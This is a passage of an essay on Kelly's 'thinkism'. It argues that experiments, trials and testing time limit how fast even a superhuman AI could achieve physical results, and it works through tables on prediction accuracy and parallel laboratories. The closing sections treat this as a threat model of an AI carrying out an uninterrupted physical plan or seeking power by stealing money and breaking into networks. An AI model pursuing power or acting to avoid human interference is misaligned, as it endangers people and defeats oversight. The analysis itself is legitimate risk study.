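In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly (2008), a founding editor of *Wired*, made the classic argument that even an AI smarter than any human would have to wait for experiments. He imagines that such an AI appears in 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He thinks people who expect instant breakthroughs confuse intelligence with work, a mistake he calls thinkism. Nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything ever written about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. A simulation can run fast, but somebody has to check it against real cells, which still grow and age at their normal speed.

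Kelly accepts that AI would speed science up, perhaps a lot. His argument is strong for ageing but weaker for science in general, as one of his own examples shows. He quotes a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours as an example of thinkism. AlphaFold, developed since then, can predict the shapes of most proteins far faster than people can measure them. It learned from a huge number of shapes that people had already measured, so old experiments replaced new ones. That fits both Yudkowsky's claim that people don't get everything they could out of their data and Kelly's claim that somebody has to collect the data first.

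AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, which needs no data from the outside world. In 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Alexander reports, and Claude found the faster method for 3SUM after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

An AI that can check its answers quickly can succeed without predicting well. Suppose only one in a thousand of its attempts is right. If each check takes a minute, it will find a correct answer after about 17 hours on average. If each check takes a week, it will need about 19 years, unless it can run many checks at once. Results like the one on 3SUM are therefore impressive evidence of how well AI can reason, but weak evidence that it could build a new machine without testing it.

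Medicine is near the other extreme. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, after a trial with some 30,000 volunteers. An AI that designed the vaccine in two seconds would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Part of that time was spent waiting for enough volunteers to catch the virus, and a bigger trial would have shortened the wait. But even a very large trial couldn't quickly show whether a drug helps 60-year-olds live to 100, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted survival to that age.

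Automated laboratories help when running more tests would shorten the wait. Suppose a machine has a dial with a million settings, only one of which works. Each test takes a week and shows only whether the setting is too high or too low.

| | Testing every setting in the range | Simulation first narrows it to 1,000 settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test at a time | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 999 tests at once | 2 weeks | 1 week |

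The simulation is far too imprecise to find the right setting, but it halves the time in both rows. The robots save even more time. Neither can cut the time below a week, because someone has to test at least once to be sure.

### How much prediction each speed needs

The same kind of arithmetic shows how good an AI's predictions must be for it to finish a physical plan in a given time. Suppose again that the plan has five steps, each attempt at a step takes a week, the AI makes one attempt at a time, and nobody interferes. To have a 90% chance of finishing in time, the AI needs the following success rates.

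| Time available | Chance that each attempt must have of working |
| --- | --- |
| 5 weeks | 98% |
| 3 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 15% |
| 2 years | 8% |

Only a plan as short as five weeks needs something close to near-perfect prediction. A plan that takes days needs even better prediction, because the AI would have to skip the tests. With two years, the plan can succeed even if more than nine in ten attempts fail, and the AI needs little beyond competent engineering and a place to work.

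More laboratories can substitute for better predictions. If the AI could make ten independent attempts each week, the figure for five weeks would fall from 98% to 32%. The attempts would have to differ in ways that mattered, since ten copies of a flawed design would all fail.

The table also assumes that each step takes a week to test. If each took three months, the five-week plan would take 15 months, however intelligent the AI was. An AI that sought power through computers, by stealing money or breaking into networks, could test an idea in seconds and make thousands of attempts a day. It might make a lot of progress within days with ordinary foresight, though it would still depend on people to keep the power stations running.
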